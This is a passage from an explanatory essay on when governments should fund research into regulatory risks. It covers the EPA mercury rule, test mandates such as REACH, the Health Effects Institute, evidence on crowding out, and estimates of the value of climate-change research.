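The EPA also listed harms to the heart, the immune system and wildlife, but gave no figures for them. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not considered costs when it decided to regulate. Masur and Posner believe that the gap between $9.6 billion in costs and $5 million in benefits influenced the Court, and that a fuller account of the benefits might have saved the rule.

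They work through a hypothetical estimate of one missing figure. About 16.7 million adults would be exposed to the mercury. If the mercury gave each of them a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal heart attack each year, it would kill about 335 people a year, and a 2% reduction would save between six and seven of them. At the EPA's value of $7.4 million per life, saving them is worth just under $50 million, ten times the value of the saved IQ points.

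Masur and Posner chose the 1 in 50,000 risk purely for illustration, but it shows why publishing a guess is useful. Other people can correct an agency's estimate only if they can see it. A heart specialist who thinks the risk is ten times higher can say so, and everyone can see that the benefit would then rise to almost $500 million.

The new total is still only about $55 million against $9.6 billion. To break even, the rule would have to prevent about 1,300 fatal heart attacks a year. Since it removes only 2% of the mercury, the mercury would have to be causing about 65,000 fatal heart attacks a year among the 16.7 million adults. Heart disease of every kind kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year, which is about 40,000 in a group of that size. People who disagree about the exact risk can therefore still agree that no believable prior about heart attacks would justify the rule on these exposure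 figures.

The other missing benefits could in principle fill the gap. All the unquantified benefits would have to be worth about $570 a year to each exposed adult, in return for 2% less mercury. That seems a lot, but the EPA may have undercounted the people exposed, because it included only households that catch freshwater fish. If every American adult benefited, the benefits would need to be worth only about $40 a year to each. A study of how much mercury from power plants reaches people who buy their fish in shops could therefore have been more useful than a more precise estimate of the risk to anglers.

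All of this leaves out the largest benefit, which is that the equipment that removes mercury also removes fine particles. The EPA valued that at between $37 billion and $90 billion a year, but conceded that it could not count it when deciding whether mercury needed regulating. For society, however, the rule was worth having even if reducing mercury did no good, so further research on mercury would have been worth nothing for choosing between this rule and no rule. The research could still have been valuable for deciding whether to make the rule stricter, which Masur and Posner think the EPA might have done if it had counted all the benefits.

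The mercury rule suggests that an agency can start with the break-even point. If every believable estimate falls on the same side of it, the decision is clear without a prior. If believable estimates fall on both sides, as with the rear-view cameras, the agency has to say which it believes and why. A published prior is then better than an unexplained judgment, and the agency also needs one to work out whether more research would be worthwhile.

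Both methods can become an excuse for not doing that research. Revesz welcomes break-even analysis in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), unless it diverts attention and money from measuring the benefits. He notes that federal funding has helped significantly in making some important categories of benefit measurable. Sunstein himself argues in *We Test* (2022) that the most promising remedy for regulators' ignorance is to test rules before adopting them, ideally in randomised trials.

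### Agreeing on a study without agreeing on the risk

If nobody agrees that the product has a 10% chance of being harmful, a funder can also do a break-even analysis of the study itself. Without a study, the product is worth selling if its chance of being harmful is below 20%. But the imperfect $5 million study is worth paying for if that chance is anywhere between about 4% and 51%. If the chance is much lower, the product is probably safe enough to sell even if the study flags it, and if the chance is much higher, the product is too risky even if the study clears it.

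Someone who puts the chance of harm at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% will therefore disagree about whether to sell the product today. They should still agree to pay for the study, which is worth $13 million if the chance is 5% and $44 million if it is 40%. They have to agree on how reliable the study is and how bad the harm would be. But agreeing that a question needs research can be much easier than agreeing on what to do in the meantime.

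This may not hold if the regulator plans for the worst case instead of choosing a single probability. Heyen, Goeschl and Wiesenfarth (2015), in *Risk Assessment under Ambiguity*, model such a regulator and find that caution sometimes leads to more research and sometimes to less. One example is based on the 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* in Europe, when officials blamed Spanish cucumbers for an infection that most likely came from German bean sprouts. In the model, the regulator must ban one of the two, gaining €500 million if it chooses correctly and losing the same amount if it doesn't. A regulator who considers both equally likely to be the source chooses a medium-sized research programme. A cautious one, who allows for any probability between 37.5% and 62.5% and plans for the worst, pays for a larger programme.

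The result can be different when the regulator has a safe option, such as refusing to approve a new pesticide. In the product example, suppose the regulator thinks the chance of harm could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. It plans for 60%, so it bans the product. Even a favorable study result would lower its estimate only to 25%, which is still above the 20% limit. The regulator would keep the ban whatever the study found, so it has no reason to pay for the study. If the true chance were 5%, society would lose a product worth $150 million on average, and nobody would find out. Heyen and colleagues suggest that a separate institution should decide how much research to do, to avoid this problem.

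## When to pay for research and when to make companies do it

If a government decides a study is worth its cost, it can pay for the study, order a company to run it, or choose something in between. The choice determines who pays, who designs the study, and who sees the result.

### Seven routes

| Route | Who pays | Who does the work | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test mandate: a legal duty on a company to study its own product | The company | The company or a laboratory it hires | The company, though the regulator sees it |
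| Liability: damages for harm | The company, if it chooses to investigate | The company or a laboratory it hires | The company, unless a court orders disclosure |
| Industry levy: a compulsory charge on every company in a market | All the companies | Researchers chosen by a public body | Usually the public |
| Jointly funded institute | Government and companies | Researchers chosen by the institute | The institute, which publishes it |
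| Public laboratory | Taxpayers | Government scientists and contractors | The public |
| Research grant: push funding, paid before anyone knows the result | Taxpayers | Mostly universities, sometimes companies | Usually the researchers |
| Pull incentive: a reward promised for a successful result | Taxpayers, if someone succeeds | Anyone who expects to win | Usually the winner |

Who controls the study can matter much more than who pays. In the earlier product example, the study caught 80% of harmful products, wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones and was worth $46 million. Suppose a regulator orders the maker to run the study at its own expense. The maker would lose its product if the study found harm, so it uses fewer animals and stops early. The study now catches only 20% of harmful products, wrongly flags 2% of safe ones and is worth about $12 million.

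The weak design has cost society $34 million. Taxpayers have saved the $5 million price of the study, but most of that saving is a cost shifted to the maker. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, society's gain is only $1.25 million. On these figures, a mandate is better than a publicly funded study only if keeping the maker's study honest costs society less than $1.25 million.

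Mandates also assign testing to the company, which usually knows its product best. A company that has to pay for tests will count their cost when deciding whether to sell the product at all. Mandates also spare the government the expense of testing a very large number of products. Spending $5 million on each of the 42,578 chemicals in use in the United States would cost more than $200 billion.

A levy makes companies pay for research without letting them design it. Companies also can't save money by waiting for each other to pay. Italy charges drug companies 5% of what they spend on promotion and uses part of the money for independent research on medicines.

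Pull incentives work best when a funder can describe a good result in advance, such as a treatment that cures a particular infection. They are less suitable for measuring harm, because a prize for showing that a product is safe, or dangerous, rewards researchers for reaching that conclusion. The funder could instead reward any study that meets a published standard, but this is close to buying the study.

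### Four questions in order

A funder can narrow down the routes by asking four questions:

1. Would the answer change a decision? If not, nobody should pay for it.
2. Can a regulator tie the question to one company's product, or to a few companies that sell the same thing?
3. Can the regulator order those companies to answer, and check what they send back? If so, a test mandate is usually the best route.
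4. Does the question span many products, or none? If one industry makes all of them, a levy or a joint institute may work. Otherwise taxpayers have to pay.

Governments should therefore fund research on questions that matter to a decision but that a regulator cannot require, or cannot trust, a company to answer. Chemicals provide examples of each step.

**Would the answer change a decision?** At the FDA's request, the US National Toxicology Program spent about $30 million and more than ten years studying rats and mice exposed to the kind of radio waves that mobile phones emit. In 2018 the programme reported clear evidence of heart tumours in male rats, but the FDA did not think the finding applied to people who use phones and saw no reason to change the safety limits. The FDA could have said before the study which results in rats would lead it to reconsider the limits. If there were none,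 the money would have been better spent on a different study.

A regulator can fairly easily tie a research question to a product when the question is about the basic toxicity of an industrial chemical, because the chemical has a name and a known list of manufacturers and importers. This is much harder for a disease with many causes or a pollutant from thousands of sources.

A government can make companies do research by requiring data before they can sell a product. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has done this since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data, and the requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that register the same substance have to share the results of animal tests and divide the cost. This lets a company that pays for a test recover part of the cost from its rivals,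 which it could not do if they waited for the result. After 12 years, a newcomer can use the data in its own registration without paying.

In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act so that the EPA can order the tests it needs to assess a chemical's risk without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. But an existing chemical can stay on the market while the agency waits for the data, so its manufacturer has less reason to hurry than a European company that cannot sell a chemical without registering it. The EPA also has to justify each order. In 2024 a federal appeals court set aside an EPA order to test the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane on birds, because the agency had not adequately shown why it needed the test.

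The legal scholar Laurence Tai has proposed that regulators begin with a rule harsher than they want, to give companies a reason to produce evidence against it. Wagner (2016), in *Holding Tight to the Reigns in Harnessing Industry Influence*, finds the logic sound but points out that a company might prefer to lobby Congress or the president, or to challenge the rule in court on grounds unrelated to the facts.

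Such rules can put pressure on companies even when they only require companies to report what they already know, and regulators sometimes relax them. The EPA has proposed narrowing its reporting rule for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The proposed exemptions include mixtures containing 0.1% PFAS or less and imported articles, according to Loof (2026) in *Regulatory News*. The agency argues that the change would remove unnecessary and duplicate reports while preserving the key information.

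A mandate can also drive a useful product off the market. Suppose a chemical earns its maker $3 million and brings society $30 million, and a $5 million test would be worth $8 million. The maker would rather drop the chemical than pay for the test. With $3 million from the government, the maker could run the test and still profit if the chemical proved safe. REACH reduces this problem by requiring less data on chemicals that companies make in small amounts.

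**Can the regulator check the answer?** Under REACH, companies need approval for their plans before they start the more demanding animal tests, so the regulator can object to a weak design before the company pays for the test. The European Chemicals Agency also has to examine at least 20% of registration files in detail, which still leaves a company with a poor file a good chance of avoiding a detailed check.

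**Does the question span many products, or none?** REACH and the US law both work mainly chemical by chemical, but people encounter many chemicals at once. No company sells the mixture in a river or in household dust, so regulators have no obvious company to order to study it. Individual companies also have little incentive to develop better test methods. A cheap, reliable substitute for a two-year animal study would save money on thousands of later tests, but each manufacturer would save only on the few it had to run itself. It makes sense for government to fund both kinds of research, through a public laboratory or a grant. The same applies to the phone study, since phones from every manufacturer emit similar radio waves.

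### Bias in company-funded studies

A company can influence a study without faking any data. It can run a short study, use a small sample, test a dose that is unlikely to cause harm, or compare its product with a weak competitor. It can also decide not to publish.

The best evidence that company funding biases research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results about whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Some of it could have a cause other than bias, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect their product to do well.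 Still, a regulator who only checks that a laboratory followed its procedures could miss bias in the choice of what to study.

The gap can be much larger in research on harm. In 2005, vom Saal and Hughes counted animal studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. They reported that 94 of 104 government-funded studies found effects at low doses, compared with none of 11 company-funded studies. The count does not show which side was right. University researchers can also be biased, since a surprising harm is easier to publish than no effect. In 2018 the National Toxicology Program reported few clear effects at low doses in a large experiment it ran with the FDA. Some university scientists in the wider project disagreed with that reading.

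Companies' forecasts of what a regulation will cost are easier to check, because the actual cost becomes known later. Wagner reports that industry typically overestimates it by a factor of two, citing a review in which initial estimates were at least double the actual costs for 11 of 12 regulations. Estimates for a 1974 workplace limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, exceeded $1 billion, but a later survey put the cost at $228 million to $278 million.

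Regulators still need information from the companies they regulate, which are often the best source on the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, *Seeking Truth for Power*, 2004). When Firestone tyres began to burst, the US road-safety agency had to work out how much heat, underinflation, the tyres themselves and the vehicles they were fitted to had each contributed, and the industry held much of the technical knowledge.

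They describe companies' silence as a collective-action problem. An industry may gain if nobody talks, but a single company might gain more by talking, for example if it can influence the rule to suit itself better than its rivals. They argue that giving one company this influence can be worthwhile if the regulator learns enough to write a better rule. But the company will tend to share the facts that favour it.

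Wagner is more worried about the cost of checking what companies submit. Agencies have limited staff, and companies can overwhelm them with data that is accurate but useless. An agency may also accept a company's claims for fear that a court will overturn its rule if it appears to have ignored them. More information from companies can therefore leave an agency worse off, unless it also has the money to check what it receives.

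The most direct remedy is to let the company pay for the study but have someone else control it. A regulator can choose the laboratory, fix the design before the study starts, and require the company to hand over the raw data whatever the result. It can also pay for independent repeats of a random sample of studies, so that companies can't predict which results it will check.

### The Health Effects Institute

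The United States tried mandating research on vehicle exhaust before it tried a joint institute. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Slides by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) describe the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. Relations between the EPA and the industry were poor, and neither had much reason to believe the other's research. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for an alternative, and HEI opened in 1980 as an independent nonprofit.

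Research on vehicle exhaust suits joint funding because fumes from different makes mix in the same air. It would be very hard to show that one company's cars had caused a particular case of asthma, but the industry that makes the cars is easy to identify. *HEI Sponsors* says that the Health Effects Institute typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the worldwide motor industry, and lists more than 20 vehicle and engine makers.

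The sponsors help choose the subjects but do not run the studies. A federal grant record published by HigherGov, a database of government awards, sets out the process:

- HEI consults its sponsors and others on a five-year research plan.
- A research committee invites competing proposals, has outside experts assess them, and selects and oversees the studies.
- The board gives final approval to the funding after reviewing how the committee made its selection.
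- A separate review committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
- HEI publishes a report on every study it funds.

Publishing every report makes it hard for a sponsor to hide an unwelcome result, and the separate review committee does not have to judge studies it chose. Sponsors could still influence research by keeping an awkward question out of the plan.

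The best-known test of HEI's independence came after the EPA set new limits on fine particles in 1997. The limits relied on two studies that linked the particles to early deaths, the Harvard Six Cities study and an American Cancer Society study. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned the studies' reliability. HEI arranged an independent reanalysis that kept the participants' details private, and in 2000 the reanalysis confirmed the original findings. The Health Effects Institute's own *HEI Annual Report 2025* calls this a landmark. The result is good evidence of independence because it went against industry critics even though HEI depends heavily on industry money.

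The model can be slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review, found that six years after HEI opened, it had started 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million and completed four. The model also depends on sponsors who can reduce their support. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), but the five-year award that began in September 2025 is worth $15 million.

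A joint institute also needs companies willing to join. Vehicle makers were already legally required to do research and faced regulation whatever they did, so a trusted answer was useful to them. An industry that could keep selling its product without any studies would have much less reason to pay for half of an institute.

### Whether public money replaces private research

The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from grants to companies for commercial projects.

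The US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress created in 1982, requires large federal research funders to set aside a share of their budgets for small companies. The share was 0.2% in the first year and applied to agencies awarding at least $100 million in research contracts and grants, according to an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Officials want to back projects that will succeed, which may be the ones that least need their help.

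Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to separate the effect of the grants from differences between the companies that won them and those that didn't. Larger companies and those that already did more research won more grants, so a simple comparison would have made the grants look effective. He modelled the awards and the companies' research together in a set of equations. The grants had no effect on employment, and each dollar of public money replaced about a dollar that the company would have spent itself.

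Later research on the same programme is more favourable. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy. Officials had ranked the applicants in each competition, so she could compare companies just above the cutoff with similar ones just below it. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had little effect. The small grants may have let companies test ideas that investors considered too uncertain, which would make them close to payments for information.

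For research outside companies, the strongest evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) had to deal with the possibility that the NIH spends most on fields that are already promising, where companies would have patented more even without public money.

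Azoulay and colleagues used the way the NIH allocates grants to study how funding affects patenting. Expert committees score applications, and each institute then funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are of similar quality, so luck largely determines which of them receive money. Some research areas happen to have more applications just above the cutoff than expected, which gives them a windfall. The researchers compared how many patents followed in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

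Researchers tested whether NIH funding crowded out company research by counting all the private patents in related areas, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. Each extra $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The total would not have risen if public research had simply replaced company research. About half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to study.

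Results across whole industries are mixed, but most of the newer ones suggest that public funding doesn't crowd out private funding. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of studies and found mixed results, with weaknesses in how many of the studies tried to identify cause and effect. Busom (2000) found that public money completely replaced private money in about 30% of the Spanish companies she sampled, while Klette and Møen (1997) found little sign of crowding out among high-technology companies in Norway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) used changes in defence spending, which governments mostly make for military reasons, and found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours more public research, calls crowding out a myth, but Wallsten's result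 shows that it can happen.

None of these studies measures research on harms that companies don't want to find. They use patents, revenue and venture capital, which are signs that someone can sell something, whereas an information gap exists because nobody can sell the missing information. Some advocates still cite the NIH result. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* uses it to support public funding for research on making AI systems reliable. The better argument for funding research to fill an information gap is that there is no private research on the question for public money to replace.

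A different kind of crowding out is more likely for research on harm. If a chemical company expects a public laboratory to test its product, it has a good reason to wait, and taxpayers pay for a test that the government could have made the company provide. A government can avoid this by charging the company for the test afterwards, or by refusing to let it sell the product until the test is complete.

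### Agencies may also prefer not to know

Stephenson argues in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that public officials also tend to do too little research, because an official bears most of the effort of investigating a question while almost all the benefit of a better decision goes to the public. In an example he takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a judge can settle a difficult case quickly or spend a long time getting it right, but the better ruling mostly benefits other people. Even officials who care about their work have this problem, because a small improvement to a health law can be worth far more to the public than to the person who drafted it.

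Paying officials for good research is difficult because their effort is often hard to observe, as is whether a decision turned out well. A larger budget helps, but the agency may spend part of it on things it values more than research. Stephenson therefore focuses on changing what an agency gains from knowing more, which depends on how well it expects to do with and without the research.

One way to encourage a regulator to do research is to make it choose between banning a product and leaving it alone. It then has more reason to find out how dangerous the product is than if it could choose a safe-looking compromise such as a licence. The disadvantage is that the compromise may be the best policy. Another way is to give the regulator more freedom to act on surprising results, because it has little reason to investigate an option it is not allowed to choose.

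Stephenson's example of a pollution rule shows how these aims can conflict. The rule's benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The agency thinks the rule would cost 40, but the legislature thinks it would cost 60. If the legislature imposed a procedural burden of 20 on the agency, a fully informed agency would adopt the rule only when the legislature wanted it to. But a burden of 10 would give the agency the strongest reason to find out the true benefit, because without research, adopting and rejecting the rule would look equally good to it.

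The numbers show why the legislature might accept this. Finding out the true benefit is worth 12.5 to the agency if the burden is 10, but only 8 if it is 20 or zero. Suppose the research costs the agency 10:

| Burden on the agency | What the agency does | Average gain to the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Skips the research and adopts the rule | −10 |
| 10 | Does the research and adopts the rule if the benefit exceeds 50 | 7.5 |
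| 20 | Skips the research and does not adopt the rule | 0 |

With a burden of 10, the agency adopts some rules that the legislature considers too expensive, but the legislature still does better than it would with an obedient agency that knows nothing. These figures leave out any cost of the burden to anyone else.

Similarly, requiring more proof before an agency can act can encourage research up to a point. But if the standard is too high, the agency may decide it will never have enough proof and stop trying.

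An agency can also do too much research. Agencies can use more study to put off an unpopular decision, and the delay does harm if they already know enough to improve on current policy. This is another reason to ask at the start which results would change the decision.

A legislature can also use competition. It can ask several bodies to investigate the same problem and reward the one with the best proposal, although this duplicates some work and may tempt them to exaggerate. It can also give each side of a dispute its own researchers. Stephenson warns that this can fail when the legislature will act only if two different pieces of evidence point the same way. If supporters of one policy are asked to find the first piece and supporters of a rival policy the second, neither group can win with its own evidence alone or expects the other to help, so neither has a reason to do the research. A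 single neutral body might have done all of it.

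## Research on the effects of climate change

Governments have paid for most of the research on the effects of climate change. A regulator can order a manufacturer to test its own chemical, but it cannot order a power company to measure the damage from its own carbon dioxide, because the gas mixes with everyone else's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018), in its background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, notes that carbon dioxide quickly spreads through the entire atmosphere and that roughly half of it stays there for hundreds of years. The harm is therefore global, and much of it will fall on people who are not yet born.

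### Why emitters do not pay to find out

A company that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year accounts for about 0.03% of the 38 billion tonnes that the world emits from fossil fuels. If a $100 million study of the damage from climate change were worth $1 billion to the world, and the company's share of the benefit matched its share of emissions, the company would gain about $260,000. It could lose far more if the study led a government to charge $50 per tonne, because it would then owe $500 million a year at its current emissions. Even a 1% chance of that charge would cost the company $5 million a year on average.

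The Straits Times' *‘Trying to bury the science’* reports that oil and gas companies also face dozens of lawsuits in US courts that depend on whether scientists can link particular extreme weather events to climate change.

Exxon had some incentive to study climate change. In the late 1970s it fitted a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea, and its scientists later built climate models. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63–83% of the projections its scientists reported were consistent with the warming that followed. An oil company plans decades ahead, so it has some use for a forecast of how far the planet will warm and how governments might respond. It has much less reason to estimate the cost of the damage and publish the result. Exxon's scientists did publish some of their work in journals,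 but for years afterwards the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

Countries also receive only part of the benefit from the climate research they fund, though a larger part than companies do. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output. If it also received a quarter of the benefit from climate research, it would gain from paying for a study alone only if the study's total benefit were more than four times its cost. Many studies could meet that standard, and the US government has spent heavily on climate research. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) reports that spending under the programme, which coordinates research at 15 federal agencies, was $1.0 billion in 1990 and $4.2 billion in 2023, in 2023 dollars.

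### From a thermometer to a price per tonne

The research starts with observation, and scientists at the University of California set up the first long-term monitoring of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere in the 1950s, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*. Long records help scientists measure warming because temperatures vary naturally from year to year. *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula in which the error in a measured warming trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2, so doubling the length cuts the error by almost two-thirds. Satellite instruments add further errors because their calibration drifts and a new instrument never exactly matches the one it replaces.

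Researchers use climate models to estimate how temperature and rainfall would change under a given scenario for future emissions. A model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them in short time steps. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers have to approximate them, which is a major reason why models predict different amounts of warming.

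Economists and health researchers estimate the effects of warming. They often compare the same place in hot and cool years, so that differences in soil or wealth between places do not distort the result. US maize yields, for example, rise with temperature up to about 29°C and fall steeply above it. Researchers have estimated deaths from heat and cold in a similar way. To estimate property damage, they combine expected flood depths with records of repair costs. All of these methods rely on past weather. They can overstate the harm, because farmers with decades to adapt may switch crops, or understate it, because there are no records of conditions that have not yet occurred.

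The last step is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists run a combined model of the climate and the economy twice, adding one extra tonne in the second run. If *D*ₜ is the world's damage in year *t* in the first run, *D*′ₜ the damage in the second and *r* the discount rate, then

social cost of carbon = Σₜ (*D*′ₜ − *D*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

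The discount rate matters a great deal because the harm lasts so long. At a rate of 2%, $100 in damage 100 years from now counts as about $14 today. At 3% it counts as about $5, and at 5% as less than $1.

US agencies have used the social cost of carbon to assess regulations since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). A rule that costs $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids looks worthwhile if the social cost of carbon is $190, the figure the EPA adopted in 2023, but not if it is $51, the figure the government used just before that.

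### What the research has narrowed

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The meteorologist Jule Charney chaired the first major assessment of it for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1979. Later estimates come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research.

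| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The estimated range for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled hardly changed between 1979 and 2013, then narrowed by half in the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The comparison with 1979 is rough, because Jule Charney's group worked from the results of two modelling teams and gave no probability, while the IPCC's ranges have at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. Researchers narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence: how clouds and other parts of the climate respond to warming, how much the planet has warmed since the 19th century, and how temperatures changed in the distant past.

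Narrowing the range of warming estimates is useful because damage probably rises faster than temperature. If damage grows with the square of the warming, it is nine times as high at the top of the 1979 range as at the bottom, and about 2.6 times as high for the 2021 range. Greater uncertainty can also raise the expected damage even if the average warming stays the same. On the same assumption, an even chance of 2°C or 4°C gives an expected damage of 10 (the average of 4 and 16), compared with 9 for a certain 3°C. For this reason, Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argue that the IPCC's 2013 changes, which lowered the bottom of the range and dropped the best estimate, may well have been bad news.

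Economists have not narrowed the damage estimates in the same way. In 2016 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, summarised three leading models, in which warming of 3–4°C would leave world output in 2100 between 1% and 4% lower. One of them, FUND, found that warming of less than 3°C would slightly increase output. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimated that 1°C of warming reduces world output by 12%, which implies a social cost of carbon above $1,000. Its figure is much larger because it compares output with the global average temperature instead of each country's own temperature. This approach picks up more of the effect of storms and other extreme weather, but relies on a small number of unusually warm or cool years.

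Researchers have found errors in some of the high estimates of economic damage from climate change. In 2024, *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change*, by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, estimated that high emissions would reduce world income by 62% by 2100. Other researchers found that the estimate fell to 23% without Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025.

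Even a single team's estimate of the social cost of carbon covers a wide range. *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂* (Rennert et al., 2022) put the average at $185 per tonne, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming*, a history of Nordhaus's DICE model from 1992 to 2017, found that the model's economic parts had changed much more than its climate parts.

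Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether US agencies should count harm in other countries, and more research cannot settle that. During Donald Trump's first term, US agencies used figures of roughly $1 to $7, mainly because they counted only harm within the United States and used higher discount rates.

Better research could narrow the remaining uncertainty, but most of the US money has gone to agencies that study the physical climate. NASA accounted for 42% of the programme's spending in 2023. The EPA, which had to estimate the cost of climate damage for its own rules, accounted for 0.5%, and its $21 million was almost the same as in 1990. These figures are broken down by agency, not subject, so they give only a rough idea of how little went to estimating damage. They also exclude the cost of satellites and other observing networks, which would increase the share spent on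 physical science.

### What climate knowledge is worth

*What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (Nordhaus and Popp, 1997) suggests that this balance was wrong. Nordhaus and Popp took a model of the climate and the economy, made its main inputs uncertain, and calculated how much the world would gain from learning the true values sooner. Learning them a year earlier was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. Three-quarters of that value came from knowing the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions.

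That is roughly $2 billion to $4 billion in 2023 dollars, no more than the US programme spent that year. By this estimate, the programme would have to answer every major question at least a year sooner for each year of funding to justify its cost. But the result depends on damage estimates from the 1990s, which were low. If the damage is greater than people thought then, learning about it sooner is worth more.

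Later estimates are far higher. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports Chris Hope's estimate that better information about the transient climate response, which is how much the planet will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, could be worth $10 trillion. Hope calculated the best path for world emissions using the existing range of estimates for this response, and again using a range about half as wide. Getting the information in 2030 instead of 2020 lowered its value by about $0.6 trillion, or $60 billion for each year of delay. His main assumption is that the whole world would follow the best path once it was known.

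Cooke and colleagues valued CLARREO, a proposed NASA satellite mission that would measure temperature trends more accurately. In their model, the world makes no extra effort to cut emissions until satellites show with 95% confidence that the planet is warming by more than 0.2°C a decade. It then switches to whichever of three lower emission paths has the greatest expected benefit. If climate sensitivity were between 3.4°C and 4.7°C, CLARREO would provide that confidence in 2040. Existing satellites would do so that early only if the sensitivity were at least 8.5°C. Acting sooner would be worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5%, $9 trillion at 3% and $1.07 trillion at 5%.

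At a 5% discount rate, if the world always responded with the steepest of the three cuts, an earlier signal would leave it $1.2 trillion worse off, because the cuts would cost more than the damage they prevented.

The $9 trillion estimate assumes that everyone waits for one measurement and then acts together, which is its weak point. Some governments began cutting emissions long before any satellite data could provide 95% confidence, and others may not cut them even afterwards. If there were only a 1% chance that an earlier signal would change world policy in this way, the estimate would shrink to $90 billion. Cooke and colleagues also assumed that by 2020 scientists would have greatly reduced the uncertainty about how much particles in the air cool the planet.

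An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated that each year's delay to the mission would cost $250 billion, counting only the damage avoided and not the cost of cutting emissions. That is more than 100 times the value Nordhaus and Popp put on learning everything a year sooner, and none of these totals is reliable enough to base funding decisions on.

Break-even analysis is more useful. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents $190 of damage and costs $90, for a net gain of $100. The US programme's $4.2 billion would then pay for itself if the research led the world to avoid an extra 42 million tonnes a year, or about 0.1% of its emissions. If the net gain were only $10 a tonne, the figure would be about 1%. This ignores any value the research has for people who plan flood defences or choose crops. The programme as a whole is probably worth its cost, though not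 necessarily every part of it is.

### What companies do sell

Some companies make money by estimating climate risk. Insurers license catastrophe models from firms such as Verisk and Moody's, which bought the modelling company RMS for about $2 billion in 2021. These models simulate thousands of possible years of storms, floods or fires. For each event, they estimate which insured buildings would be damaged, how badly, and how much the insurer would owe.

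The modelling firms can profit because they sell the results of their models and keep the models themselves secret. The secret parts include the code, the addresses and rebuilding costs of insured properties, and the curves that relate wind speed or flood depth to damage, which the firms fit to insurers' claims records. Much of the data used to simulate the weather is public. In the United States, it includes the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's records of Atlantic hurricanes since 1851, the Geological Survey's elevation maps and river gauge readings, and the results of publicly funded climate models. A single modelling firm would have little reason to pay for a century of river measurements that its competitors could also use.

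The firms also answer a narrower question, because most property insurance lasts a year and an insurer mainly needs to know what it might pay out next year. It can raise its prices later if the risk grows. It does not need to know how much of the risk comes from carbon dioxide, what will happen in 2080, or how a drought affects farmers who have no insurance. Even combining all insurers' models would therefore not produce an estimate of the social cost of carbon.

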